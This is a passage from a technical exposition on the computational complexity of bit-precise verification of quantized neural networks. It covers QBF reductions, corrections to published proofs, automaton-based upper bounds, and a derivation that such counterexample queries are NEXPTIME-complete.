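Without the check, the network could accept false formulas, such as "there exists x₁ such that for all x₂ and x₃: x₁ equals x₂ ∨ x₃". This formula is false because x₁ comes first and must have the same value for all four combinations of x₂ and x₃. The table for x₁ has a single entry, so z should be 0000 or 1000. If z were 0100, the first copying step, with a shift of 1, would give 0100 + 0010 = 0110, and the second, with a shift of 2, would give 0110 + 0001 = 0111. That is the string for x₂ ∨ x₃, so the formula would appear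 to be true. The mask for x₁ is 0111, and 0100 & 1000 is 0000, so the check rejects the input.

### Correcting the printed shifts

Some of the shifts in the appendix are different from those derived here:

| Gadget | Purpose of the shift | Printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | start of the ones | 2^u | 2^u |
| Universal | end of the ones | 2^(2u) | 2^(u+1) |
| Universal | copying step j | u + j | 2^(u+j) |
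| Existential | mask | 2^u | 2^u |
| Existential | copying step j | "analogously" | 2^(u+j−1) |

The second shift was probably meant to be 2 · 2^u, or 2^(u+1). The printed value, 2^(2u), is correct only for u = 1. For u = 0, both shifts in the subtraction are 1, so the difference is 0 and the first universal variable is 0 in every case. The formula "for all x₁: ¬x₁" is false, but the printed shifts make x₁ 00 and its complement 11, so the query has a counterexample.

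The printed copying shift, u + j, is never correct because it is always smaller than the required shift, 2^(u+j). In the example, it would shift 0100 by 1 instead of 2 and produce 0110.

The argument that a true formula leads to a counterexample contains another slip. It sets the input of the all-ones gadget to 0, but this input has to be the all-ones string because the gadget passes it on unchanged.

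The doctoral thesis *Learning verifiable representations* (Lechner, 2022) reprints the proof with the same exponents. These errors do not invalidate the theorem, because the text correctly describes which string each part of a gadget should produce, and the corrected shifts produce it.

### Testing all cases in parallel

The main part of the output formula is the QBF without its quantifiers. Each variable becomes the string from its gadget, each "and", "or" and "not" becomes the corresponding bitwise operation, and the result must equal the all-ones string. The rest of the output formula consists of the checks on x_g and the truth tables.

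For the example, the network has two four-bit inputs, x_g and the table input z, and the output formula requires

(x₁ | x₂) & (~x₁ | ~x₂ | x₃) = 1111,

where | is the bitwise OR. Once x_g is 1111, there are four possible tables for x₂:

| Table | x₂ | x₁ ∨ x₂ | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃ | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0000 | 0101 | 1111 | 0101 |
| 01 | 0101 | 0101 | 1011 | 0001 |
| 10 | 1010 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |
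| 11 | 1111 | 1111 | 1011 | 1011 |

Only the table 10 gives 1111. The table 11 fails at the second position because x₂ = 1 makes the second clause false when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0. Of the 256 possible inputs to this network, only the one with x_g = 15 and z = 8 is a counterexample.

The formula "there exists x₂ such that, for all x₁, x₁ differs from x₂" is false. It has one universal variable, so the width is 2. The shifts for x₁ are 1 and 2, and its string is 01 − 00 = 01. No universal variable comes before x₂, so the table for x₂ has one entry. The check allows z = 00 and z = 10, and copying turns them into 00 and 11.

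| z | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ differs from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 | 10 |

Neither result is 11, so the query has no counterexample. To differ from x₁ in both cases, x₂ would have to be 10, and the gadget can't produce this string from an input that passes the check. Swapping the quantifiers gives x₂ a table with two entries. The table 10 then fills the whole width, and the result is 11. The order of the quantifiers affects the query only through the length of the tables and the number of copies.

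### Why the translation is correct and short

If the QBF is true, its existential variables have truth tables that make the quantifier-free part true for every assignment to the universal variables. One input gives each gadget its table followed by zeros and sets x_g to the all-ones string. On this input, all checks succeed, each gadget produces the right string, and every bit of the final result is 1, so the input is a counterexample.

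Conversely, suppose some input satisfies the output formula. The checks then guarantee that x_g is the all-ones string and that each z consists of a table followed by zeros. The universal gadgets compute their strings from x_g alone, so these strings list all the cases. Since every bit of the result is 1, the tables in the input work in every case, and the QBF is true.

The translation also has to be polynomial. There is one gadget per variable and one for the all-ones string. Each copying step uses three neurons and there are at most k steps, so a gadget has at most 3k + 4 neurons, not counting those that only pass values on. (The appendix gives 2k + 4, which is also linear in k.) The weights are single digits, and the shifts and cut-offs are at most 2^k, so each takes at most k + 1 bits. Henzinger and colleagues give the size of the whole query as O(n³ + n·|φ|), for a QBF with n variables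 whose quantifier-free part has length |φ|.

### An earlier proof with the same strings

In 2012, Kovásznai and colleagues had already used the idea of storing all cases in one long string to show that bit-vector formulas are NEXPTIME-hard when widths are written in binary. They reduced from the variant of QBF in which each existential variable has its own dependency list, and they used the same patterns, which programmers call binary magic numbers.

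That proof used no network, because its formulas could shift and add. With the universal variables numbered from 0, the equation (U << 2^i) + U = ~0 defined the pattern U of variable i, where << shifts left and ~0 is all ones. For example, with four bits and i = 0, shifting the pattern 0101 gives 1010, and the two add up to 1111.

They kept an existential variable from depending on variable i by comparing its string with a shifted copy of itself. In one of their examples, an existential variable may depend on only the first of three universal variables. The equations leave two of the string's eight bits free and force the string to be those two bits repeated four times. The existential gadget produces the same kind of string by copying.

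The specification language of the 2021 theorem has no shifts and no addition. Deciding whether a formula in this language has a solution, without a network attached, is NP-complete. In the reduction, the network supplies the missing shifts and additions. Henzinger and colleagues therefore attribute the additional hardness to the network, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language.

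### What the authors leave open

Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that most applications need only Boolean combinations of linear inequalities, in which each inequality contributes a single truth value. The output formula in the proof instead applies "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings, so one operation combines 2^k pairs of truth values. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ordinary robustness query is PSPACE-hard.

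For the upper bound, they note only that the problem is in NEXPTIME, because an algorithm can guess an exponentially long input and run the network on it in exponential time. They left the exact complexity as future work. Alsmann and colleagues have since proved tighter upper bounds for several versions of the problem. They also describe the 2021 result as widely misunderstood, and stress that it proves PSPACE-hardness, not PSPACE-completeness.

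Lechner's thesis is worded a little more cautiously than the 2021 paper, which introduces the theorem by calling the quantized problem "harder" than the idealized one. The thesis calls it "potentially harder" and adds that a bad input may be too long to serve as a certificate for NP.

Long inputs alone don't prove that a problem is hard, since there could be a shorter certificate. The reduction from QBF rules out short certificates for these queries unless NP = PSPACE, because such certificates would put every PSPACE problem in NP.

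## Upper bounds: guessing an input and reading it bit by bit

Henzinger and colleagues proved a lower bound, which leaves open how much harder the problem might be. In a May 2026 paper, Alsmann and colleagues give algorithms that establish upper bounds on its complexity. They sort counterexample queries by the kind of network and the specification language.

Besides idealized networks, they consider already quantized networks and networks with rational weights, for which the width of the arithmetic is written in binary. These are the results as Alsmann and colleagues state them:

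| Network and arithmetic | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized network | NP-complete | not treated |
| Already quantized network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights run in fixed-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights run in floating-point arithmetic, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights run in floating-point arithmetic, any exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

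The results in the first two rows are well supported. In the lower three rows, the proofs for linear specifications and for fixed-point arithmetic with bit-vector specifications don't cover every case.

### Guessing an input for an already quantized network

For an already quantized network, the certificate is a bad input. An algorithm guesses this input, checks that it meets the input condition, runs the network with its rounding and overflow rules, and checks the output. An 8-bit digit classifier with 784 pixels has inputs of 6,272 bits, so any bad input is short enough to serve as a certificate. Running the network takes polynomial time because each addition or multiplication handles numbers no longer than the stored weights.

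Over the real numbers, the same certificate required a proof that some bad input has a short description. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) also use such a lemma in *Iterated Narrow Networks* before they guess a rational input and run a ReLU network on it exactly. In a quantized format every input is short, so this proof is unnecessary. Alsmann and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem that solvable linear programs have short solutions. The argument doesn't need this theorem, and relying on it would be a problem because a linear program for an activation pattern describes exact arithmetic, not the rounded computation.

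Bit-vector specifications don't change the result. Evaluating a bit-vector formula on given strings takes polynomial time, so the final check remains easy.

To prove NP-hardness, Alsmann and colleagues reuse the 3SAT gadgets, whose constants 0, ½ and 1 are exact in any reasonable format. One neuron adds up all the clause outputs, so the bit width grows with the logarithm of the number of clauses. This growth can be avoided by giving each clause its own output and having the output specification require each of them to be 1, instead of adding them up. Three-bit integers from −4 to 3 are then enough, because the input condition 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 leaves only the values 0 and 1, and no clause gadget produces a number outside the range. The query is therefore NP-hard even at a width of three bits.

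### Linear specifications when the width is in binary

If the description gives only the width, an input can be exponentially longer than the description. Alsmann and colleagues argue that queries with linear specifications are still in NP. Their algorithm quantizes the network, guesses a short input and runs the network on it. They again use the linear program for the activation pattern to justify considering only short inputs. They also assume that quantizing the network takes polynomial time.

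A weight of 1/3 violates this assumption. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, so rounding it to f places after the point leaves about f digits. If f is 1,000,000, writing down the quantized weight takes about a million steps, and each extra zero in f multiplies the work by ten. The same is true of every fraction whose denominator in lowest terms is not a power of two. So under the assumption, the width can be exponential only if every weight has a short binary expansion, as 3 and ¼ do.

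Even then, the argument fails for some networks, such as one with inputs x and d, both between 0 and 1, and outputs 3x + d and d/4. The forbidden outputs are exactly 1 and 0, respectively. In exact arithmetic, the only solution is d = 0 and x = 1/3, which is short. Fixed-point arithmetic can't represent 1/3, but it rounds d/4 to 0 if d is small enough.

With four fractional bits, all values are multiples of 1/16. The second output is 0 only if d is at most 3/16 (when rounding down), and the first requires 3x + d = 16/16. The only solution is d = 1/16 and x = 5/16, which is 0.0101 in binary. With a million fractional bits, x must again be the pattern 0101…01, now a million bits long. This query can be described in a few dozen symbols, so no input of polynomial length is a counterexample.

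This doesn't refute the theorem, because a certificate can describe the input without writing it out. All values are integers when measured in units of the last bit, and "z is x times p/q, rounded down" becomes the two inequalities qz ≤ px ≤ qz + q − 1. Once the certificate specifies which ReLUs are active and which neurons overflow, the query is a system of integer linear inequalities. If the weights have short binary expansions, the coefficients are short too, and the width appears only in constants such as 2^f.

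By a standard theorem of integer programming, if such a system has an integer solution, it has one close to any given real solution. If the real solution is a corner of the region that the inequalities define, the nearby integer solution consists of numbers of the form (u + v·2^f)/D, where u, v and D are short integers. In the example, x is (2^f − 1)/3 units. If the integer part is also exponentially wide, the form has another term for its upper limit. An algorithm can check the inequalities by comparing the short coefficients, without writing out 2^f.

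This repair puts the query in NP for fixed-point networks whose weights have short binary expansions. It doesn't extend to weights like 1/3, because the rounded weight is an f-bit number and appears as a coefficient. For networks with such weights, guessing and writing out the whole input shows only that the query is in NEXPTIME, so membership in NP remains unproved. The floating-point entries for linear specifications use the same flawed argument.

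### An automaton that reads one bit position at a time

With bit-vector specifications and the bit width written in binary, the PSPACE algorithm never stores a whole input. It uses a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state. Each symbol contains one bit of every network input and output. The automaton accepts a string if the network computes those outputs from those inputs and both specifications hold, so a counterexample exists exactly when the automaton accepts some string.

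The idea is older than the verification of quantized networks. Wolper and Boigelot, in *On the Construction of Automata from Linear Arithmetic Constraints* (2000), build an automaton for any linear equation over the integers. For x − y = 2, it reads the bits of both numbers from the most significant end, and its state is the value of x − y so far. Each new position doubles this value and adds the difference of the two new bits. Once the value gets too large, it can never reach 2, so the automaton needs only finitely many states, however long the numbers are.

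*Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata* (Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to idealized ReLU networks. It builds automata for multiplication by a constant, addition and ReLU, and combines them into one for the whole network. Real numbers have infinite binary expansions, and some have two (0.0111… equals 0.1), so these automata must read infinite strings and recognize when two strings represent the same number. Fixed-width numbers avoid both complications, but the automaton for a whole network can still have exponentially many states.

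Alsmann and colleagues therefore describe it as a succinct automaton, which consists of two short programs. One takes two states and a symbol and decides whether the symbol leads from the first state to the second. The other decides whether a state is accepting. This avoids writing out the list of states, as long as each state has a short description.

Their automaton for fixed-point arithmetic starts with the least significant bit, as in addition by hand. Its state contains:

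- a counter for the current bit position
- a carry for each weighted sum
- a remainder that collects what falls below the last bit kept
- a guess of the carry that rounding will produce
- the activation pattern, also guessed at the start

A fractional weight moves bits to the right, so the lowest output bit can depend on input bits that the automaton hasn't read yet. The automaton therefore has to guess the rounding carry, and at the end it accepts only if the guess is consistent with the remainder. When rounding to the nearest number, for instance, the carry must be 1 exactly when the remainder is at least half a unit.

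### A run for one neuron

In stored integers, the example neuron from the beginning has the weighted sum 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4, which it divides by 4 and rounds down. As long as the neuron is active and doesn't reach its maximum, this means

3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 = 4y + ρ,

where the remainder ρ is 0, 1, 2 or 3. For rounding down, it is simplest to guess ρ at the start and include it in the carry. The initial carry is then −4 − ρ. At each position, the automaton adds 3 times the bit of x₁ and 2 times the bit of x₂, subtracts 4 times the bit of y, and divides by 2, because the next bit counts twice as much. If the result is not an integer, the run fails.

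For the inputs 3 and 5 and the output 3, the strings are 0011, 0101 and 0011. With the guess ρ = 3, the run is:

| Position | Bits of x₁, x₂, y | Calculation | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | −4 − 3 | −7 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | (−7 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | (−3 + 3 + 0 − 4) / 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | (−2 + 0 + 2 − 0) / 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | (0 + 0 + 0 − 0) / 2 | 0 |

The final carry is 0, so the two sides of the equation are equal and the automaton accepts. With ρ = 2, the first step would give −5/2 and the run would end. The guess 0 also fails at the first position, and the guess 1 fails at the second. If the output string were 0010 instead, every guess would fail, because the remainder would have to be 7.

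When a neuron outputs zero, the automaton instead checks that every bit of y is 0 and that the sum is negative. For the inputs 0 and 0, the carry starts at −4. Repeatedly halving it and rounding down gives −2 and then −1, where it stays, so the sum is negative. For an overflow, the automaton checks that y is the largest number in the format.

The carry in this example stays between −9 and 9, because 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. Widening the numbers from four bits to a million only lengthens the counter, to 20 bits, and the whole state still fits in 30 bits. For a larger network, the state contains one carry per neuron and the current bits of the hidden neurons. The automaton guesses these hidden bits at each position and discards them after their last use.

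Bit-vector specifications are easy to add because bitwise operations never combine bits from different positions. For each equality, the automaton keeps a flag that changes from 1 to 0 at the first position where the two sides differ. For example, if y must be even, written y & 0001 = 0000, the output 0011 changes the flag at the first position. At the end, the automaton applies the specification's "and", "or" and "not" to the flags.

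Fröhlich and colleagues had used nearly the same method in 2013 for bit-vector formulas that allow shifts by one place. They translated each equality into a small circuit that reads one bit of every variable at a time, starting with the least significant, and used a counter to stop at the correct bit width.

### Searching without storing the path

The remaining step is to decide whether the automaton accepts any string. This means finding a path from the start state to an accepting state in a graph with exponentially many nodes. If the width is a million, the path has about a million steps, so storing it would use too much memory.

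A nondeterministic algorithm could keep only the current state, guess the next symbol and state, check the step with the transition program and then erase the old state. An ordinary algorithm can replace the guessing with a recursive search. To check whether a million steps can lead from state p to state q, it tries every state m as the halfway point. For each m, it checks whether half a million steps can lead from p to m, then reuses the same memory to check whether another half a million can lead from m to q.

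Each level of this recursion halves the number of steps, so about 20 levels are enough, and the algorithm stores only a few states per level. It may take exponential time because it tries every possible halfway point at every level, but the memory stays polynomial. Alsmann and colleagues combine this upper bound with the 2021 lower bound to conclude that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

### Weights that are fractions

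Weights with long binary expansions, such as 1/3, are a problem here too, because the automaton can't store a million digits. But the transition program can compute any single digit when needed. To find digit i after the point of a positive fraction p/q, it computes the remainder r when p·2^(i−1) is divided by q. The digit is 1 if 2r ≥ q, and 0 otherwise.

This is long division that skips every step but the last. The number 2^(i−1) may be exponentially long, but the program only has to compute its remainder modulo q. It can do this by modular exponentiation, which squares repeatedly and reduces every result modulo q, in about log i rounds. For example, to find the millionth binary digit of 1/3, the program computes the remainder of 2^999,999 divided by 3, which is 2. Since 2·2 is at least 3, the digit is 1.

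However, knowing the digits of the weight isn't enough to multiply by it, because each bit of the product depends on many pairs of bits from the two factors. Alsmann and colleagues bound the carry by the number of inputs times the largest weight, which stays small for small integer weights like 3 and 2 in the example. But in units of the last bit, 1/3 rounded to f places is an integer with about f bits, so the carry can also be about f bits long.

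A small network shows how serious this is. With four fractional bits, the weight 1/3 becomes 5/16. One neuron multiplies the input x by this weight, and the output neuron subtracts three times the result from x. In exact arithmetic, the output is always 0. In fixed-point arithmetic, the input 9 gives 9 − 3 · 45/16 = 9/16. In binary, the network shifts 1001.0000 four places to the right, giving 0000.1001. With a million fractional bits, the same weights (1/3, 1 and −3) shift an integer by a million places. An automaton that reads one position at a time would have to store all the bits in between.

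The difficulty would not arise if the arithmetic multiplied by the exact fraction and rounded only the result, since the inequalities 3z ≤ x ≤ 3z + 2 need only small carries. But that would be a different arithmetic, in which 9 times 1/3 is 3 instead of 45/16. The PSPACE bound also holds if the integer part has only polynomially many bits. The rounded weight differs from the exact one by less than one unit in the last place, so the error in the product depends mainly on the integer part of x. The automaton can guess that part at the start, keep it in its state and check it at the end.

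When both the integer part and the fractional part are exponentially wide, the proof fails, and the PSPACE entry may be wrong. Fröhlich and colleagues showed that bit-vector logic with widths written in binary is PSPACE-complete if formulas may shift only by one place, but NEXPTIME-complete if they may shift by any constant. A network with a weight of 1/3 can shift by f places, and one with a weight of ½ can shift by one. If the string is arranged in rows of f bits, these two shifts connect each bit to its neighbours in a grid. Covering an exponentially large grid with matching tiles is a standard NEXPTIME-complete problem.

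### Why floating-point exponents get in the way

In floating-point arithmetic, long shifts occur even in ordinary addition. A floating-point number consists of a significand, which contains the digits, and an exponent, which sets the position of the point. Before adding two numbers, the hardware must align them by shifting the significand of the smaller one right by the difference between the exponents. To add 1.0110 · 2² to 1.0000 · 2⁵, it rewrites the smaller number as 0.0010110 · 2⁵.

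In this example, each bit of one number lines up with a bit three places away in the other, so an automaton must buffer three bits. If the significands have a million bits and the exponents differ by half a million, it must buffer half a million bits. Describing one state would then take exponentially many bits in the size of the query, so the automaton would no longer be succinct.

Alsmann and colleagues avoid this by fixing the exponent width E and letting only the significand grow. They point to bfloat16 and single precision, which both have 8-bit exponents but significands of different lengths. The exponents can then differ by at most 2^E − 1, or 255 for E = 8, so the automaton can store each neuron's exponent and a buffer of that length. The printed proof stores only E bits per neuron, which is too few, but a buffer of 2^E − 1 bits is still constant in size because E is fixed. The same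 limit applies when two nearly equal numbers cancel and the result has to shift left until it starts with a 1, because a longer shift would take the exponent out of its range.

The exponent doesn't have to be very wide for this method to fail, since 20-bit exponents can already differ by a million. The method fails once the exponent width may grow with the size of the query, even if it grows no faster than the number of digits in the significand's width.

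For floating-point arithmetic in general, Alsmann and colleagues prove only a NEXPTIME upper bound for bit-vector specifications. They suspect that the problem may be harder than PSPACE, and leave open whether alignment can be used to prove NEXPTIME-hardness. Fröhlich and colleagues' result on shifts makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Their formulas can shift any string by a chosen distance, whereas in floating-point addition the distance depends on the numbers being added, and rounding discards the bits that no longer fit.

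## Where the extra hardness comes from: widths, shifts and specifications

The two main papers on quantized networks disagree about what makes bit-precise verification harder than the idealized problem. Henzinger and colleagues point out that deciding whether a bit-vector specification has a solution is in NP without a network, and conclude that the additional hardness "really comes from the quantized neural networks". Alsmann and colleagues reply that the cause is the richer specification language, not quantization, because verifying quantized networks against linear specifications stays in NP.

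Both arguments show that one part of the problem is easy by itself and conclude that the other part causes the hardness. That doesn't follow, since two parts that are easy separately can be hard in combination.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The hard queries combine a network, a bit-vector specification and a width written in binary. Without any one of these, the problem drops back to NP:

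| Removed | What remains | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The network | A formula with bitwise operations and equality, width in binary | NP-complete |
| The bit-vector specification | A network with linear specifications, width in binary | NP-complete, if weights are fractions with short binary expansions |
| The binary width | An already quantized network with bit-vector specifications | NP-complete |

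The first row supports the explanation by Henzinger and colleagues, and the second supports the one by Alsmann and colleagues. The third row, also a theorem by Alsmann and colleagues, counts against their explanation because it allows the full bit-vector language, yet the problem is still no harder than for idealized networks.

The jump can't be explained by non-convexity either, although Alsmann and colleagues stress that bit-vector specifications can describe non-convex sets, where the straight line between two points may leave the set. The condition "y is at most 2 or at least 5" also describes a non-convex set, but it needs only linear inequalities and an "or", and a certificate can record which alternative holds. Bit-vector specifications are different because a single operation acts on every position of a string, which is how the QBF proof tests all cases at once.

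For the third row, the width doesn't have to be in unary. Kovásznai and colleagues proved in 2012 that writing widths in binary doesn't raise the complexity if the largest width in a formula is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of its variables and constants. Among the standard benchmarks they checked, one family tests a circuit that detects overflow when multiplying b-bit numbers. Its formulas need 2(b − 2) variables, so the width grows only linearly with the number of variables, and the family is in NP. Another family computes the upper half of a product and fails the condition because it uses the same number of variables at every width. Ordinary 8-bit networks easily meet the condition.

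### How shifts change the complexity of bit-vector formulas

The combination of a network and a specification is hard because a neuron can shift a string and the specification language can't. Fröhlich and colleagues showed in 2013 how much depends on shifts, using bit-vector formulas without any network. With widths and shift distances written in binary, they found three levels:

| Operations in the formula | Bits that can affect each other | Complexity |
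|---|---|---|
| Bitwise operations and equality | Only bits at the same position | NP-complete |
| The same, plus shifts by one place | Neighbouring bits | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, plus shifts by any constant | Bits at any chosen distance | NEXPTIME-complete |

The proof for the first level starts with a formula that has m equalities and a solution in which every variable is a string of a million bits. Some of the equalities may be false in this solution, for instance because the formula requires x and y to differ. Each false equality has at least one position where its two sides differ. We keep one such position for each false equality and delete all other positions from every string.

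Bitwise operations compute each position separately, so deleting positions leaves the remaining bits of every term unchanged. True equalities remain true, and each false equality still has a position where its two sides differ. At most m bits per variable are therefore enough. If the formula contains constants, one also keeps the lowest k positions, where k is the length of the longest constant, because all constants have only zeros above those positions.

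Conversely, a solution with k + m bits can be extended to any larger width by repeating the leftmost bit of every variable. So the formula has a solution at width one million exactly when it has one at width k + m (or at the full width, if that is smaller). A solution of that size is a short certificate, so the problem is in NP.

For example, the conditions "x differs from y", "x & y is not 0" and "x | y = ~0" contain three equalities, so three bits are enough. One solution is x = 111 and y = 001. Repeating the leftmost bit of each gives a million-bit solution in which x consists of ones and y is 0…01.

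The argument fails if the formula contains a shift, because deleting a position changes which bits are neighbours. For example, x = 0100 and y = 0010 satisfy y = x >> 1, where >> is a right shift. Deleting the second bit from the left in each string gives x = 000 and y = 010, which do not satisfy the equation because 000 >> 1 = 000.

### Comparing neighbouring bits

A shift by one place lets a formula compare each bit with the next, which is enough to count and so to list all cases of a quantified Boolean formula. Fröhlich and colleagues order the cases so that the innermost universal variable changes fastest, the opposite of the order in the network gadgets. For the earlier formula "for all x₁ there exists x₂ such that for all x₃: (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)", this gives the strings x₁ = 0011 and x₃ = 0101. Read column by column, they are the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11.

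Two equations force the strings to have these values:

- x₃ << 1 = ~x₃
- x₁ << 1 = x₁ xor x₃

Bitwise xor gives 1 where two strings differ. It is short for (a & ~b) | (~a & b), so it adds nothing to the language. Shifting a string left puts each bit where its left neighbour was, so the equations compare every column with the next. The first equation makes x₃ change at every step. The second makes x₁ change exactly when x₃ is 1, which is how a carry works when adding 1. In the last column, the shift brings in zeros, so the count has to end at 11 and wrap around to 00. Counting back from 11 determines every other column.

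The variable x₂ may depend on x₁ but not on x₃, so its string may change only where x₁ changes. The formula enforces this with a mask m = ~((x₁ << 1) xor x₁), which marks the places where x₁ stays the same, and the equation x₂ & m = (x₂ << 1) & m. Here m is 1010. The string 1100 satisfies the equation because both sides are 1000, and it also makes both clauses true in all four cases. The string 1010, which would make x₂ change whenever x₃ changes, fails because the left side is 1010 and the right side is 0000.

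Such a formula compares only neighbouring bits, so an algorithm can read the strings position by position and remember very little, which gives the matching PSPACE upper bound. Fröhlich and colleagues also worked out which other operations a formula can use while the problem stays in PSPACE. Addition is one, because a carry moves only to the next position. The others include comparisons such as "less than", reading a single bit at a given position, and multiplication by a constant, which breaks down into doublings and additions.

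Multiplying two variables makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete because multiplication can express shifts. Repeated squaring produces 2^c in about log c multiplications, and multiplying by 2^c shifts a number left by c places. Extracting a block of bits from a string also makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete, because x is y shifted left by c exactly when the upper part of x equals the lower part of y and the last c bits of x are 0.

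The million-bit formula about x + y and y + x, which grew to a gigabyte when expanded for a SAT solver, uses only addition, so it belongs to the PSPACE level. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere (2015), in *Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, suggest giving such formulas to a symbolic model checker, which explores the states of a small circuit step by step, instead of expanding them this way.

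### Comparing bits at a distance

Shifts by one can express only nested dependencies, in which each existential variable depends on all universal variables before it. Shifts by any constant let a formula exclude a dependency on any single universal variable, which the NEXPTIME-complete variant of QBF requires.

No ordinary order of quantifiers can express the following claim: for all u₀ and u₁ there exist x, which may depend only on u₀, and y, which may depend only on u₁, such that x differs from y exactly when u₀ and u₁ are both 1. If y comes after x, y can depend on everything that x depends on.

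With four cases, the strings are U₀ = 0101 and U₁ = 0011. Since x depends only on u₀ and y only on u₁, their strings X and Y have the forms abab and ccdd. The claim requires X xor Y = 0001. It is false because X and Y each contain an even number of ones, so their xor does too, while 0001 has only one. If y could depend on both universal variables, Y could be any string, and X = 0000 and Y = 0001 would make the claim true.

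The 2012 proof forces X into the form abab with the equation X & U₁ = (X >> 2) & U₁. The shift by two places lines up each case where u₁ = 1 with the case that differs from it only in u₁. In general, variable uᵢ needs a shift of 2^i places.

### A derivation: binary shifts make the query NEXPTIME-complete

In the model of Henzinger and colleagues, every neuron has its own shift, written in binary in the problem description. A neuron can therefore perform the operation that separates the first level of bit-vector formulas from the third. Combining the published results gives a stronger lower bound than the 2021 theorem. This bound is derived below and is not stated in either of the two network papers.

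Start with a bit-vector formula Φ over strings of w bits that uses bitwise operations, equality and right shifts by constants. Three steps turn it into a counterexample query:

1. Name the shifted terms. For each term of the form t >> c, starting with the innermost, introduce a new variable v, add the condition v = t, and write v >> c instead of t >> c. Afterwards, only variables have shifts.
2. Build the network. Give it one input per variable. For each input, add an output neuron with weight 1, bias 0, shift 0 and cut-off w. For each term v >> c, add an output neuron whose only input is v, with weight 1, bias 0, shift c and cut-off w.
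3. Write the output formula. Take Φ with its added conditions, and replace each variable and each term v >> c by the output neuron that computes it.

The output formula now contains no shifts, so it is a legitimate bit-vector specification. There is no condition on the inputs.

As in the QBF gadgets, the neuron for v >> c shifts v right by c places, and the neurons with shift 0 return their inputs. The clamp changes nothing, because ⌊v/2^c⌋ lies between 0 and 2^w − 1. An input therefore satisfies the output formula exactly when it is a solution of Φ.

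The query is also short. It has one input and one neuron per variable, one more neuron per shift, and the same binary numbers for w and c as in Φ.

The remaining step is to find NEXPTIME-hard formulas that contain only the permitted operations. The formulas of Kovásznai and colleagues from 2012 nearly do. All their strings have the same width, 2^k for k universal variables, and they exclude dependencies with right shifts. But they define the pattern of universal variable i by (U << 2^i) + U = ~0, which needs a left shift and an addition. The following equation does the same with right shifts:

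U xor (U >> 2^i) = ~0 >> 2^i

The right side has 2^i zeros followed by ones. The shifted copy of U also starts with 2^i zeros, so U must too. Every later bit on the right side is 1, so each later bit of U must differ from the bit 2^i places to its left. U must therefore consist of alternating blocks of 2^i zeros and 2^i ones, as required. For example, with four bits and i = 0, U is 0101, and 0101 xor 0010 = 0111, which is 1111 >> 1.

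For the claim about x and y above, the network has five inputs: U₀, U₁, X, Y and a string g for the ones. The output formula joins six conditions with "and":

| Condition | What it enforces |
|---|---|
| g = ~0 | g is 1111 |
| U₀ xor (U₀ >> 1) = g >> 1 | U₀ is 0101 |
| U₁ xor (U₁ >> 2) = g >> 2 | U₁ is 0011 |
| X & U₁ = (X >> 2) & U₁ | X has the form abab |
| Y & U₀ = (Y >> 1) & U₀ | Y has the form ccdd |
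| X xor Y = U₀ & U₁ | x differs from y exactly when u₀ and u₁ are both 1 |

Five output neurons return the inputs and six compute the shifted strings. The claim is false, so the query has no counterexample. If the last condition is X xor Y = U₀ xor U₁ instead, the query has the counterexample g = 15, U₀ = 5, U₁ = 3, X = 5 and Y = 3.

For k universal and m existential variables, the network has k + m + 1 inputs and at most (k + m + 1) + 2k + km neurons, so the counterexample query in the 2021 model is NEXPTIME-hard. Henzinger and colleagues had already noted a matching upper bound, so the query is NEXPTIME-complete. Proving the property is therefore coNEXPTIME-complete.

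This strengthens the main claim of the 2021 paper, which no longer depends on the unproven assumption that NP and PSPACE differ.

The derivation needs only a one-layer network in which each neuron has a single input with weight 1 and nothing is added or clamped. The ReLUs, which cause all the difficulty in idealized networks, have no effect here. The network is needed only to connect distant positions of a string, which the specification language can't do.

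### Linear specifications in the same model

The NP result of Alsmann and colleagues doesn't settle whether a linear specification also makes the problem easier in the 2021 model, since it concerns weights written as fractions, not shifts written in binary. One can still derive an upper bound that separates the two kinds of specification, assuming a standard conjecture.

Every neuron's output is 0, at its maximum, or somewhere in between, and an algorithm can try every combination of these three modes. Within one combination, the step t = ⌊s/2^c⌋ is equivalent to two linear inequalities over the integers, 2^c·t ≤ s and s ≤ 2^c·t + 2^c − 1. Adding a linear specification gives an integer linear program. The number of unknowns is at most the length of the query, although coefficients like 2^c may have exponentially many digits.

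Known algorithms for integer programming take time exponential in the number of unknowns but polynomial in the length of the coefficients. The whole procedure therefore takes exponential time, which puts the query in EXPTIME, the class of problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in exponential time. EXPTIME is contained in NEXPTIME, and complexity theorists expect the two to differ. If they do, linear specifications are easier than bit-vector specifications even when shifts are in binary. This bound does not settle whether the linear case is in NP.

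### What a shift costs as a fraction

NEXPTIME-completeness is consistent with the table of Alsmann and colleagues, which lists fixed-point arithmetic with bit-vector specifications as PSPACE-complete, because the two results are about different ways of writing down a network. In the 2026 format, a network consists of weights and biases, with no separate shift parameter. Each weight is a fraction p/q, and its size is the number of bits in p and q together.

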